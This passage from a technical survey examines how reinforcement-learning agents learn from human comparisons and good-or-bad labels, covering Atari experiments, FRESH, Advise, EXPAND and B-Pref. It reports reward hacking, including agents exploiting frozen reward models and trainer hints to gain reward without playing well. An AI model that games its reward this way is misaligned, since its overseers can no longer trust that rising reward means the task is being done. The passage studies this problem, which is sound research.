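Demonstrations mattered most in the games that require exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Qbert, agents trained with demonstrations on the shortest schedule beat agents trained without them on the full schedule. The exception was Enduro, which the tester played poorly. Agents without demonstrations reached about 1,600 points in that game, compared with 1,200 in the table.

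In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah attributed this to the method's tendency to follow the demonstrations when they conflict with the comparisons. This surprised him because he expected people to be more reliable at comparing play than at playing. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the imitation penalty during training, which helped in Enduro but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

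### Four reasons for a bad score

An agent trained on human comparisons may score badly for four reasons, according to Ibarz and colleagues:

1. The reward model doesn't fit the comparisons.
2. The agent fails to maximise the predicted reward.
3. The trainer makes mistakes.
4. The trainer wants something other than a high score.

Synthetic labels rule out the last two, since they are computed from real scores and so contain no mistakes and reflect no other goal. To check the first, Ibarz and colleagues compared the reward model's loss with the lowest loss it could reach. The loss on a tie is at least 0.69 however good the model is, so if 80 per cent of the comparisons are ties, the average loss can't fall below about 0.55. In Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss came close to this limit. In Hero, Qbert and Seaquest, it was 50 to 100 per cent higher.

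In Enduro the loss was more than four times the limit, yet the agent played well. Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips may differ by one point, and the synthetic trainer then labels the higher-scoring clip as better. The reward model learned that crashes are bad but didn't learn these tiny differences. A NIPS 2018 reviewer had asked whether the synthetic trainer was a realistic substitute for a person, who might not notice that one clip is worth 23 points and another 24. The unrealistic precision seems to have done no harm in Enduro.

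Ibarz and colleagues then plotted predicted reward against real reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If a model matches the score perfectly, all the points lie on a straight line. Models trained on synthetic labels came reasonably close in most games, especially over the longer stretches, which suggests that a poor fit was usually not the main problem.

Even perfect comparisons leave out some information. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 and to one worth 100, and both comparisons produce the same label. The model can learn the difference only if it also receives a comparison between clips worth 11 and 100. Ibarz and colleagues think this contributed to the low scores in Seaquest, in which a submarine has to collect divers and bring them to the surface. The comparisons didn't capture how much more this is worth than shooting enemies. The agent never learned to surface,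 because the reward from the extra time for shooting outweighed the small penalty for the end of a game.

Scores also depend on the learning algorithm. Without demonstrations, the deep Q-learning agent scored about 3,000 in Beamrider, compared with 10,000 for the actor-critic agent of Christiano and colleagues. In Enduro, the deep Q-learning agent scored 1,600 and the actor-critic agent scored 0. An agent's score is therefore an unreliable measure of how good its trainer's judgements were.

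The gap between human and synthetic labels could come from either of the last two causes. The synthetic trainer also answered more often, after every 100,000 steps, while contractors' answers arrived about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps. Agents with human trainers therefore spent longer with an outdated reward model.

### What wrong answers cost

Ibarz and colleagues put the contractors' mistake rate at 5 to 10 per cent but don't explain how they counted mistakes. If they counted every choice that disagreed with the score, the figure also includes deliberate choices, such as preferring the clip in which the player survives.

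To measure the effect of mistakes alone, the researchers returned to the synthetic trainer, made it give wrong answers at various rates, and trained agents on all nine games. Like the agents with human trainers, these agents had demonstrations, the full schedule and no automatic labels. Error rates of 5 to 10 per cent had a minor effect in most games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the effect was large enough to explain part of the poor result with human labels.

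The difference is probably because the player rarely scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Most pairs of clips show no reward and should be labelled as ties. Suppose that 95 per cent of 6,800 comparisons are such pairs and that the trainer gets 5 per cent of each kind of comparison wrong. The trainer then correctly picks the better clip in 323 of the 340 informative pairs. If every mistake on a tied pair means picking a winner, the trainer also gives 323 meaningless preferences among the other 6,460. About half of the preferences the reward model learns from would be noise. In a game where most clips contain points, the same error rate leaves about 19 correct preferences for every wrong one.

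The assumption that some answers are random may have helped elsewhere, since the error rate it implies roughly matches the lower end of the contractors' range. But Ibarz and colleagues, like their predecessors, reported no experiment without this assumption.

Their finding also applies only to random mistakes. The same number of mistakes could do more damage if they all occurred in one situation, for example if a contractor always mistook the same enemy for a prize.

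Other data sets contain many more disagreements with the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 55 and 60 per cent of human choices contradicted the true reward in two data sets from a simulated hand, a higher error rate than choosing at random would give. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites later work in which a 10 per cent error rate significantly lowered performance. The tolerance for label errors that Ibarz and colleagues found in most Atari games may not carry over to other tasks.

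### Helpful hints that trap the agent

If random mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of labels have little effect in Breakout and Pong, they can't explain why human labels did clearly worse there. Ibarz and colleagues found that the contractors in both games cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, which explains the result better. The agent could then gain reward by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

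In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. The contractors may have done this partly because of their instructions. Ibarz and colleagues based these on the 2017 instructions, under which a clip showing the agent dying was definitely bad.

The agent sometimes did well even when its learned reward differed from the game's score. In Qbert, the reward model trained on human labels didn't capture small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had coloured one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps its predictions still matched the score well, and the agent did about as well as with synthetic labels. Beamrider was the only game in which human labels did better than synthetic ones. Ibarz and colleagues suspect that contractors helped the agent there by rewarding behaviour that leads to points.

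Ibarz and colleagues had expected such hints to help most in games that require exploration. In their labels, contractors did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But the hints created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent keeps repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

This is likely because the reward model's input is only the last four screens, which can show that the player is walking towards a ladder but not whether the player has been there before. The model therefore can't represent a trainer's preference for exploring new places. If it learns to reward each step towards the ladder but not to penalise steps away from it, the agent may collect more reward by walking back and forth than by climbing the ladder.

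Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents went in circles for a similar reason. Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games, as in 2017, but that only protects against a bonus that is the same on every screen.

### Agents that exploit a frozen reward model

In their last main experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside the changing model, although a fixed target might be expected to make learning easier.

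In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. Ibarz and colleagues show one training run for each game, and in all three the predicted reward rises sharply while the real score collapses. This is *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designers wanted.

The labels behind these models were apparently free of mistakes, because only the synthetic-label experiments had several runs from which to choose the best. The loopholes must therefore have come from the way the model generalised. Ibarz and colleagues attribute them at least partly to imprecise timing. Each comparison concerns the total reward of a clip, so the loss barely changes if the model assigns a reward a few steps too early. If the model predicts a reward when the player is close to a key, instead of when the player picks it up, an agent can stop just short of the key and collect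 the reward indefinitely.

A reward model can look accurate on play like its training data and still fail elsewhere. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) gives an example that compares rewards learned from partly wrong labels with rewards learned from correct ones. The rewards learned from partly wrong labels were closer to the true reward on play like the training data, but further from it on the states that agents reached during reinforcement learning.

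A trainer who keeps giving feedback can correct such exploits. Once the agent spends much of its time next to the key, clips of this behaviour appear among the comparisons, and the trainer can prefer other clips. Continued feedback would also have stopped the endless Pong rallies of 2017. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and they took this as a sign that continued human feedback can effectively prevent it in Atari games.

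The evidence that agents can exploit a frozen reward model is stronger than the evidence that continuing feedback prevents exploitation. A few clear cases are enough to show the first, but showing the second takes many runs without exploitation. If exploitation occurred in half of all runs, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing none in three runs, and a one-in-two chance of seeing none in a single run. Ibarz and colleagues ran each synthetic-label experiment three times, across many games and schedules, but each human-label experiment only once. Nearly all the evidence that continuing feedback prevents exploitation therefore comes from labels provided promptly by a program with access to the game score.

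Even with continuing feedback, the agents found loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. In those cases, the feedback corrected the problem after the agent had found the loophole. This would have taken longer with contractors, whose answers came only every 1.2 million steps.

The Pong agent that dropped the ball to get an easy hit could also count as reward hacking, depending on the definition. It collected a high predicted reward for bad play, even though contractors gave feedback throughout its training. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the trainers having a different goal. But a contractor who saw a successful hit in a 1.7-second clip had no reason to object, and each new comparison could reinforce the mistake. More feedback corrects such a mistake only if the trainer can see what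 is wrong within the clip.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues were more cautious days later in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), although two of them had also worked on the Atari experiments. They called the evidence for continuing feedback preliminary and considered it an open question whether reward models can be made good enough to prevent such exploitation in practice.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which continuing feedback failed. In a small grid world, an agent waters a tomato plant the first time it visits, and earns a reward for each plant watered. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model still rewarded every visit. In every pair it had learned from, the run with more visits to tomatoes was also the better one, so the comparisons gave it no way to distinguish visiting a plant from watering it. The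 agent's true performance rose and fell as new comparisons arrived.

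## 2020: FRESH turns good-or-bad labels into extra reward

The agents trained on comparisons were not given the game's score, so when one of them found a loophole in its learned reward, only new comparisons could correct that reward. If a game has a useful score, a program can instead keep the score as the agent's goal and use the trainer's judgements to help the agent reach it. FRESH (Feedback-based Reward Shaping) does this by adding a small bonus to the agent's reward whenever the agent does what the trainer would probably have called good. An older method, policy shaping, does not change the reward and uses the trainer's labels only to choose actions. Unlike FRESH, it also includes an explicit error rate for the trainer.

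### Labels as evidence about the best action

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, objected to the usual practice of turning "right" and "wrong" into positive and negative rewards, partly because the best size for these rewards depends on how often the trainer errs. They proposed treating a label as evidence about which action is best in a given state. Their algorithm is Advise, which assumes that each label is correct with probability $C$. The first section gave its formula for a single action. Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer knows only one best action in each state, so that evidence for one action counts against the others. The probability of choosing action $a$ is then

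$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

where $\Delta_{s,a}$ is the number of "right" labels for $a$ in state $s$ minus the number of "wrong" ones. This is the same as making each probability proportional to $\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_{s,a}}$.

Suppose $C$ is 0.8, so the fraction equals 4. In some position in Bowling, "up" has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, "fire" has one "wrong" label, and the other two actions have no labels. Their weights are 16, ¼, 1 and 1, so "up" has a probability of 88 per cent and "fire" 1 per cent. For a trainer with a $C$ of 0.55, barely better than chance, the same labels would give "up" a probability of only 35 per cent.

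The agent also learns from the game by *Bayesian Q-learning*, which keeps a probability distribution for every Q-value and uses these to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. The program multiplies these probabilities by the trainer's and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent's own experience gives "fire" 70 per cent and the other actions 10 per cent each, the combined probability of "up", which the trainer's labels favour, is 81 per cent. The agent's experience can outweigh the labels once it is sure enough. If it later becomes 99.9 per cent sure of "fire", the combined probability of "fire" is about 98 per cent.

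Griffith and colleagues tested this in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, on grids of 25 and 16 squares. A simulated trainer had access to the best action in every situation, but some of its labels were wrong or missing. The table compares Advise with two ways of using labels as rewards. A score of 0 means no improvement over learning without a trainer, and higher scores are better.

| Simulated labels | Game | Reward shaping | Action biasing | Advise |
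|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| | Frogger | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| After every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.47 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| After half of all actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

(The published table seems to print the settings of two columns the wrong way round. The figures for 55 per cent follow the column heading, which agrees with the text.)

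Advise lost almost nothing when the labels were close to random, whereas the other two methods seriously hurt performance in Pac-Man. This was partly because Advise knew the true value of $C$, while Griffith and colleagues had tuned the other methods for perfect labels. They also tested Advise with wrong estimates of $C$ when the true value was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as it did without a trainer. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a poor policy when labels are rare.

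Reward shaping also produced loops. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck forever if the reward for a label was greater than 1. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels, as Advise does, also converts them into values. That is fair as a description, but the count in Advise measures how strong the evidence is and is never added to the rewards that the agent tries to maximise.

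The simulated trainer's errors were all independent of each other. Griffith and colleagues also left out delayed labels and gave no meaning to the trainer's silence. Cederborg and colleagues studied silence in 2015, according to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018). A more basic obstacle for Atari games is that Advise keeps a separate count for every state. A screen of thousands of pixels rarely repeats exactly, so almost every new screen would have a count of zero.

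### Good, bad, not sure and skip

Xiao and colleagues got round this obstacle with a neural network, the *feedback network*, which generalises from labelled screens to new ones. The trainer labels individual actions and states in a recorded game instead of watching the agent live. The program replays the game from the agent's memory, much more slowly than the original if necessary.

With an action label, the trainer rates the agent's action against the other possible actions, however good or bad the situation is. With a state label, the trainer rates the situation by the rewards the agent can expect from it. If the bowler stands at the edge of the lane, the trainer might call the state bad and a step towards the middle good. The trainer can also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording, which adds nothing to the training data but saves time and lets the trainer avoid guessing. Xiao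 and colleagues require only that the trainer can follow the game after an expert has explained it.

Training begins with 100 games of random play. The program shows the highest-scoring games first, and the trainer gives 500 labels for Bowling or 5,000 for Skiing. The agent then starts double Q-learning. Every 30 games the trainer labels more recordings, and once there are 300 new labels, the program retrains the feedback network on all the labels so far. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many labels they had by the end.

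FRESH trainers gave about one "good" label for every five "bad" ones. Knox and Stone's trainers had given overwhelmingly positive feedback, but their agent responded to it immediately. FRESH trainers label recordings, at first of random play, in which most actions are presumably poor.

Xiao and colleagues allow for a trainer whose standards change, but their algorithm gives the oldest labels the same weight as the newest. If the trainer first calls a throw good and later calls the same throw bad, the network learns something in between.

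### One best action in every state

For each screen, the feedback network outputs a probability for every action, $f^{a}(s)$, that this action is the best one. Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one action is best, so the probabilities add up to 1. If the trainer labels action $a$, with $h = 1$ for "good" and $h = 0$ for "bad", the loss is

$$L = -h \ln f^{a}(s) - (1-h)\ln \sum_{a'\neq a} f^{a'}(s)$$

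A "good" label raises the probability of the labelled action, while a "bad" label raises the combined probability of all the others without specifying which of them is better. If all four actions in Bowling start at a probability of 0.25, labelling "up" good gives a loss of 1.39 and labelling it bad gives a loss of 0.29. With a standard output layer, the "good" label also pushes the score for "up" three times as hard as the "bad" label does, in the opposite direction. With five "bad" labels for every "good" one, much of the feedback is therefore the less informative kind.

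The network also has an output $g(s)$, the probability that the state is good, with the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no question:

$$L = -h_s \ln g(s) - (1-h_s)\ln\big(1-g(s)\big)$$

The assumption of a single best action is often false. Once the ball is rolling and the player has used up the spin, all four actions have the same effect. If the trainer calls two of them good equally often, the loss is lowest when each gets a probability of 0.5, and random variation in training then determines which one the program treats as best. The agent earns no bonus for the other, although the trainer approved of it. Griffith and colleagues had the same problem in their simulations and made the assumption true by subtracting 10 points for every additional best action.

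Neither loss includes an error rate for the trainer. If the network gives an action a probability of 0.999 and the trainer calls it bad by mistake, the loss on that label is 6.9, and it grows without limit as the network becomes more certain. Christiano and colleagues capped this loss at about 3.0 by assuming that one answer in ten is random. In FRESH, random mistakes can average out over many labels of similar screens, because the best prediction for an action that the trainer calls good 90 per cent of the time is 0.9.

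### Ten votes and a threshold

Xiao and colleagues used an ensemble of ten small networks, or *heads*, for actions and another ten for states to detect screens unlike any the trainer has labelled. All twenty heads share the same image-processing layers. For each new label, the program randomly picks which heads learn from it, so the heads train on somewhat different data. The program predicts that the best action is the one with the highest average probability across the action heads, and it counts a state as good if the average output of the ten state heads is above 0.5.

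The program then checks how far the heads agree. Each action has a number, and $p_j$ is the number of the action that head $j$ prefers. The confidence is 1 minus the standard deviation of these numbers:

$$c_a = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(p_j - \bar p)^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of heads and $\bar p$ is the mean of the $p_j$. The program uses the prediction only if $c_a > 1 - \beta_a$. Xiao and colleagues set $\beta_a$ to 1.0, so the confidence has to be above zero.

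This formula treats the action numbers as quantities, when they are only names. Number the four actions 0 to 3, and suppose that eight heads vote for one action and two for another:

| Votes of the ten heads | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight for action 2, two for action 3 | 0.58 | Accepted |
| Eight for action 0, two for action 3 | −0.26 | Rejected |
| Five for action 1, five for action 2 | 0.47 | Accepted |
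| Nine for action 0, one for action 3 | 0.05 | Accepted |

The heads are equally divided in the first two rows, but the program accepts one prediction and rejects the other. An even split between neighbouring action numbers gets a far higher confidence than the near-unanimous vote in the last row. Renumbering the actions would change which predictions reach the agent. In Skiing, which has three actions, the formula rejects a prediction only if the heads split five to five or six to four between the lowest-numbered and highest-numbered actions. The share of heads that vote for the winning action would measure agreement without depending on how the actions are numbered.

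The confidence for states doesn't have this defect, since "good" and "bad" lie on a single scale. Xiao and colleagues say only that they computed it similarly. They apparently used the heads' probabilities rather than yes-or-no votes, because a threshold of $\beta_s = 0.02$ kept about 85 per cent of the predictions and $\beta_s = 0.2$ kept about 97 per cent. With ten yes-or-no votes, both thresholds would have required unanimity and so kept the same share.

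In either case, the heads measure only how much the network's answer depends on which labels it was trained on. If a trainer wrongly marks every use of spin as bad, all ten heads learn the same error, and the program predicts it with full confidence.

### What a steady bonus is worth

The agent's reward at each step is

$$r = r_e + 0.2\,r_a + 0.1\,r_s$$

Here $r_e$ is the environment reward. The action bonus $r_a$ is 1 if the agent takes the predicted best action and the prediction passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise. The state bonus $r_s$ is 1 if the next state is confidently predicted to be good. Xiao and colleagues considered shrinking the two weights over time, but found that constant weights worked well.

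They wanted the environment reward to keep a trainer's errors from limiting the agent, and they concluded from their results that "the final performance is not limited by the quality of feedback". The sizes of the rewards make this doubtful as a general claim. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns the action bonus at every step has a return of

$$\frac{0.2}{1-0.99} = 20$$

and the state bonus can add another 10. Xiao and colleagues clip the environment reward as Mnih and colleagues did, so the game never pays more than 1 at a time. If it paid 1 every 50 steps for ever, that would be worth only about 1.5.

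FRESH can recover from isolated wrong predictions, but a consistent error over a stretch of play can become part of what the agent tries to maximise. The agent loses 0.2 in reward each time it goes against a confident prediction. If a single such step earns an extra point from the game within about 160 steps, the gain outweighs the loss, and the agent can learn to ignore the prediction. If the agent has to take six steps against the predictions to reach a better position, it loses nearly 1.2, more than any single reward from the game can make up for.

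Bowling gives another reason for doubt. Because of the clipping and the late points for strikes, the game's reward gives the agent hardly any reason to aim well. The agent must have learned to tell good throws from mediocre ones mainly from the trainer, so the quality of the labels probably mattered a great deal in this game.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The idea of adding rewards for progress comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of an owner teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for progress towards a goal it had to reach on a simulated bicycle, and the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly.

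In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way of adding rewards that avoids the problem, which *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls a significant breakthrough. The designer assigns every state a number, its *potential* $\Phi(s)$, and pays the agent for changes in it. As the lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the formula, the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

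Suppose state A has a potential of 1, state B has a potential of 2, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Going from A to B adds $0.99 \times 2 - 1 = 0.98$ to the reward, and going back subtracts 1.01. With discounting, the round trip comes to $0.98 - 0.99 \times 1.01 \approx -0.02$, exactly the same as staying in A for two steps, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles.

The same cancellation works for any route. When we add up the discounted extra rewards over a run of $T$ steps, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, until only the two ends remain:

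$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If play continues forever, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If the game ends, the designer has to give the final state a potential of zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the policy that was best before is still best. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

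In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Eric Wiewiora later proved that an agent that learns Q-values with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without those rewards whose Q-values start at the potentials. Potential-based advice therefore has the same effect as setting the agent's starting estimates, and if the advice is wrong, experience of the game can correct them.

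FRESH lacks this guarantee. Its state bonus rewards the agent for being in a good state but subtracts nothing when the agent leaves it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* illustrates the difference between rewarding a high potential and rewarding an increase in potential. The action bonus is not a difference of potentials either. Xiao and colleagues warn that an agent may start going in circles, especially early on, when the trainer has not yet labelled a wide enough range of play. They therefore added a penalty that cancels the feedback network's bonus whenever the screen has changed by less than a threshold since the previous step.

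The penalty applies to an agent that stands still, such as a bowler who keeps pressing "up" at the top of the lane while the game waits for the throw. It would not apply to a bowler who steps up and down, because each screen differs from the one before, even if it matches the one before that. A potential would cover both cases.

One possible reason FRESH did not use a potential is that suitable ones may not be available when states are as complex as screen images, according to Xiao's poster *Reward Shaping for Guiding Reinforcement Learning*. Designers usually have to write potentials by hand. The FRESH paper suggests turning the feedback network's output into a potential as future research. The state output $g(s)$ seems a natural candidate because it already assigns a number to every screen. However, the network changes as new labels arrive, while the argument above assumes a fixed potential.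 Advice about actions would require a potential that also depends on the action, as in *Shaping Advice In Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### Scores in Bowling and Skiing

Xiao and colleagues tested FRESH on Bowling and Skiing because people do well at both games and deep reinforcement learning did badly. In Skiing, the player steers downhill and tries to reach the bottom quickly, pass through as many gates as possible and avoid trees and bumps. The game rewards the gates only at the end of a run. Clipping makes this reward even less useful, because a single final reward would be the same size for a few gates as for many.

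Over five runs with different labels, FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4 per cent more than the human expert score usually used for comparison. Its best score was above 200. Double DQN, the strongest of the methods without human feedback, had a published average of 70.5. In Skiing, where scores are negative and higher is better, FRESH averaged −4,400, the same as the expert. Xiao's poster gives a comparable result of −9,000 for deep reinforcement learning.

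The feedback network can also play by itself, by always taking the action it predicts is best. In Skiing, the FRESH agent did better than the network it had learned from. This is the paper's best evidence that an agent can outperform its trainer's labels, as modelled by the network. The cause is unclear because the agent also had the state labels and the anti-cycling penalty, which the network alone did not use.

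Beating a human expert is weaker evidence, because good labels could have taken the agent past the expert without any correction from the game. Xiao and colleagues report that Warnell and colleagues' Deep TAMER agents, which learned from ratings alone, had already averaged about 180 in Bowling.

### Which labels and settings mattered

Xiao and colleagues then varied parts of the method in Bowling. To save the trainer's time, they reused the labels from the main experiment and trained the feedback network on them before the agent started to learn.

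Action labels alone worked almost as well as both kinds together, and in both cases the agent beat the human expert. With state labels alone, it never scored well. That seems reasonable for Bowling, because a state label evaluates the situation an action leads to, and one step later the screen may look much the same whether the agent chose to release the ball or walk away.

With one head for actions and one for states, the average score fell below the expert's and varied widely. Scores were higher and steadier with ten heads than with one, five or twenty. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a large number of heads is harder to train and that too few give a poor measure of confidence.

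The thresholds in the main experiment kept about 97 per cent of the action predictions and 85 per cent of the state predictions, and no other combination did better. Lowering $\beta_a$ to 0.5, which rejects about 15 per cent of the action predictions, made the scores worse and less steady. So did raising $\beta_s$ to 0.2, which accepts most of the doubtful state predictions. Since the chosen threshold discards only 3 per cent of the action predictions, the ten heads may help mainly by allowing their outputs to be averaged and the state predictions to be filtered. For the same reason, the odd formula for action confidence probably made little difference to the scores.

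None of these experiments measured how wrong labels affect FRESH. Xiao and colleagues did not count their trainer's errors or add wrong labels on purpose. Some of the variation between runs comes from differences in the labels, but the accuracy of those labels is unknown. An ensemble that improves scores with one set of labels may not help when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

### Labels flipped on purpose

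A closely related algorithm did undergo such a test. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, combined the error rate of Advise with a feedback network like that of FRESH. Their algorithm, Deep Policy Shaping, has a separate output $y$ for each action, the probability that the action is optimal. These outputs needn't add up to 1, so several actions can be optimal at once. If the trainer's labels are correct with probability $C$, the probability of a "good" label is

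$$P(\text{good}) = C\,y + (1-C)(1-y)$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label that the trainer actually gave. With $C = 0.95$, the formula becomes $0.05 + 0.9y$, which is the same correction that Christiano and colleagues applied to comparisons. It caps the cost of any label at $-\ln(1-C)$. With $C = 1$, it turns back into the ordinary loss.

As in Advise, the program multiplies the network's probabilities by the agent's own and never changes the reward. It also forces the network's outputs into a range around 0.5 that narrows until they are the same for every action and no longer influence the agent's choice. Bad advice can therefore waste time, but it doesn't change the agent's goal. In the experiments, the range's width halved every 23,000 to 230,000 steps, depending on the setting.

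The test task was Reacher, in which a simulated arm with two joints has to touch a target. The agent received a reward of 1 whenever the tip of the arm was within a small distance of the target. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, a longer version of the paper, explains that a trained deep Q-network acted as the trainer for the first 10,000 steps. It labelled an action good if the action's Q-value was within 2.5 per cent of the best. Wei and colleagues flipped none, 25 per cent or 40 per cent of these labels at random and gave Deep Policy Shaping the true error rate each time. They compared Deep Policy Shaping with DQN-TAMER, the 2018 combination of Deep TAMER and a deep Q-network.

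The table shows how much more reward each method collected during learning than a deep Q-network without a trainer. The "average" columns cover 100 randomly chosen settings of the learning program. The "best" columns show the most successful of ten settings.

| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping, average | DQN-TAMER, average | Deep Policy Shaping, best | DQN-TAMER, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% | +35% | +25% |
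| 75% | +4% | +1% | +15% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% | +6% | +11% |

Wei and colleagues emphasise the averages because people who train an agent with their own feedback can rarely try many settings. On average, most of the benefit disappeared when a quarter of the labels were wrong, and the remaining 4 per cent gain was not statistically significant. When 40 per cent were wrong, DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than with no trainer, while Deep Policy Shaping did about as well as with none. An accurate error rate seems to protect the agent from harmful labels more than it helps the agent learn from them.

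The "best" columns are less reliable because Wei and colleagues picked the best of ten settings for the two methods with a trainer but kept the deep Q-network's settings fixed. Using an explicit error rate also doesn't consistently give better results in these columns, since DQN-TAMER did better at 60 per cent.

The flipped labels were spread evenly over all states and actions, and the program was given their frequency. Human trainers' errors are not spread evenly, and their frequency is unknown. Wei and colleagues did not include FRESH in the comparison, so its tolerance for wrong labels remained untested. It is probably less tolerant than Deep Policy Shaping, because its bonus never fades and its loss does not account for errors.

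### Labels with a reason attached

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addressed a different weakness of good-or-bad labels, which is that they don't show what was good or bad. In its method, EXPAND, the trainer labels an action and also marks the objects that matter for the decision, such as the ball and the two paddles in Pong. The program blurs everything else in several ways and trains the agent to keep its Q-values the same despite the blurring. This turns each label into several training examples that differ only in details the trainer considers irrelevant.

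EXPAND has no feedback network. The labels act directly on the Q-values through an extra loss. If the trainer calls action $a$ good, the loss is the gap between the highest Q-value and that of $a$:

$$L_{\text{good}} = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)$$

If the trainer calls $a$ bad and it currently has the highest Q-value, the loss pushes it down until it lies a fixed margin $m$ below the best alternative:

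$$L_{\text{bad}} = Q(s,a) - \Big(\max_{a'\neq a}Q(s,a') - m\Big)$$

Suppose the Q-values are 8 for "up", 6 for "fire" and 5 for the other two. Labeling "fire" good gives a loss of 2, and labeling "up" bad gives a loss of $2 + m$. Labeling "fire" bad has no effect, because the agent wasn't going to fire. Although their loss uses a form of advantage, Guan and colleagues follow Griffith and colleagues in treating labels as statements about the best action, regardless of the agent's current policy. COACH interprets labels relative to that policy.

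The EXPAND experiments used a taxi task and four Atari games. Trained agents supplied the labels, and hand-written programs marked the objects. In Pong and the taxi task, EXPAND learned a nearly perfect policy with 35 per cent fewer labels and steps of play than the other methods. In a shortened version of Enduro, it took 80,000 steps to score consistently above 60, while DQN-TAMER took 120,000. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same method without the marked objects. Blurring or cropping whole images without a trainer's guidance didn't help, and it worsened performance in some tasks.

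Guan and colleagues also ran a small experiment with human trainers in Enduro, partly because they expected people's feedback to be sparser and noisier than a program's. An object detector outlined the cars and lanes, and the trainers only had to remove or add outlines. In at most 30 minutes, they gave an average of 2,026 labels with marked objects, or 2,405 without marking any. EXPAND learned considerably better from the labels with marked objects than agents did from the larger number without them. Each method had three runs, and as with FRESH, nobody counted the trainers' errors.

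Marking objects makes each correct label more informative, but it also introduces a new kind of mistake. If the trainer overlooks a car that is about to block the road, the program blurs the car and trains the agent to choose the same action whether or not it is there.

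## From 2021: Measuring and withstanding noisy comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to comparisons, and Wei and colleagues flipped good-or-bad labels, but each group wrote its own simulated trainer. Most other researchers used a simulated trainer that never made mistakes. This made it hard to tell which methods would cope best with real people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a common test for methods that learn from comparisons. One of its six simulated trainers has perfect judgement, and each of the other five departs from it in one way.

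The four tasks use simulated robots, not Atari games. In two, a robot has to walk, and in the other two, a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The learning program receives measurements such as joint positions instead of screen images, and it gets informative rewards throughout. Images and rare rewards cause much of the difficulty in Atari games, and Lee and colleagues left both to future work. The later methods below, including RIME, were also tested on simulated robots or similar control tasks, so the results don't show how well these methods would work on Atari with human trainers.

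### Six simulated trainers

Each simulated trainer has access to the true reward $r_t$ at every step of a clip. It gives a clip of $H$ steps the score

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

and prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

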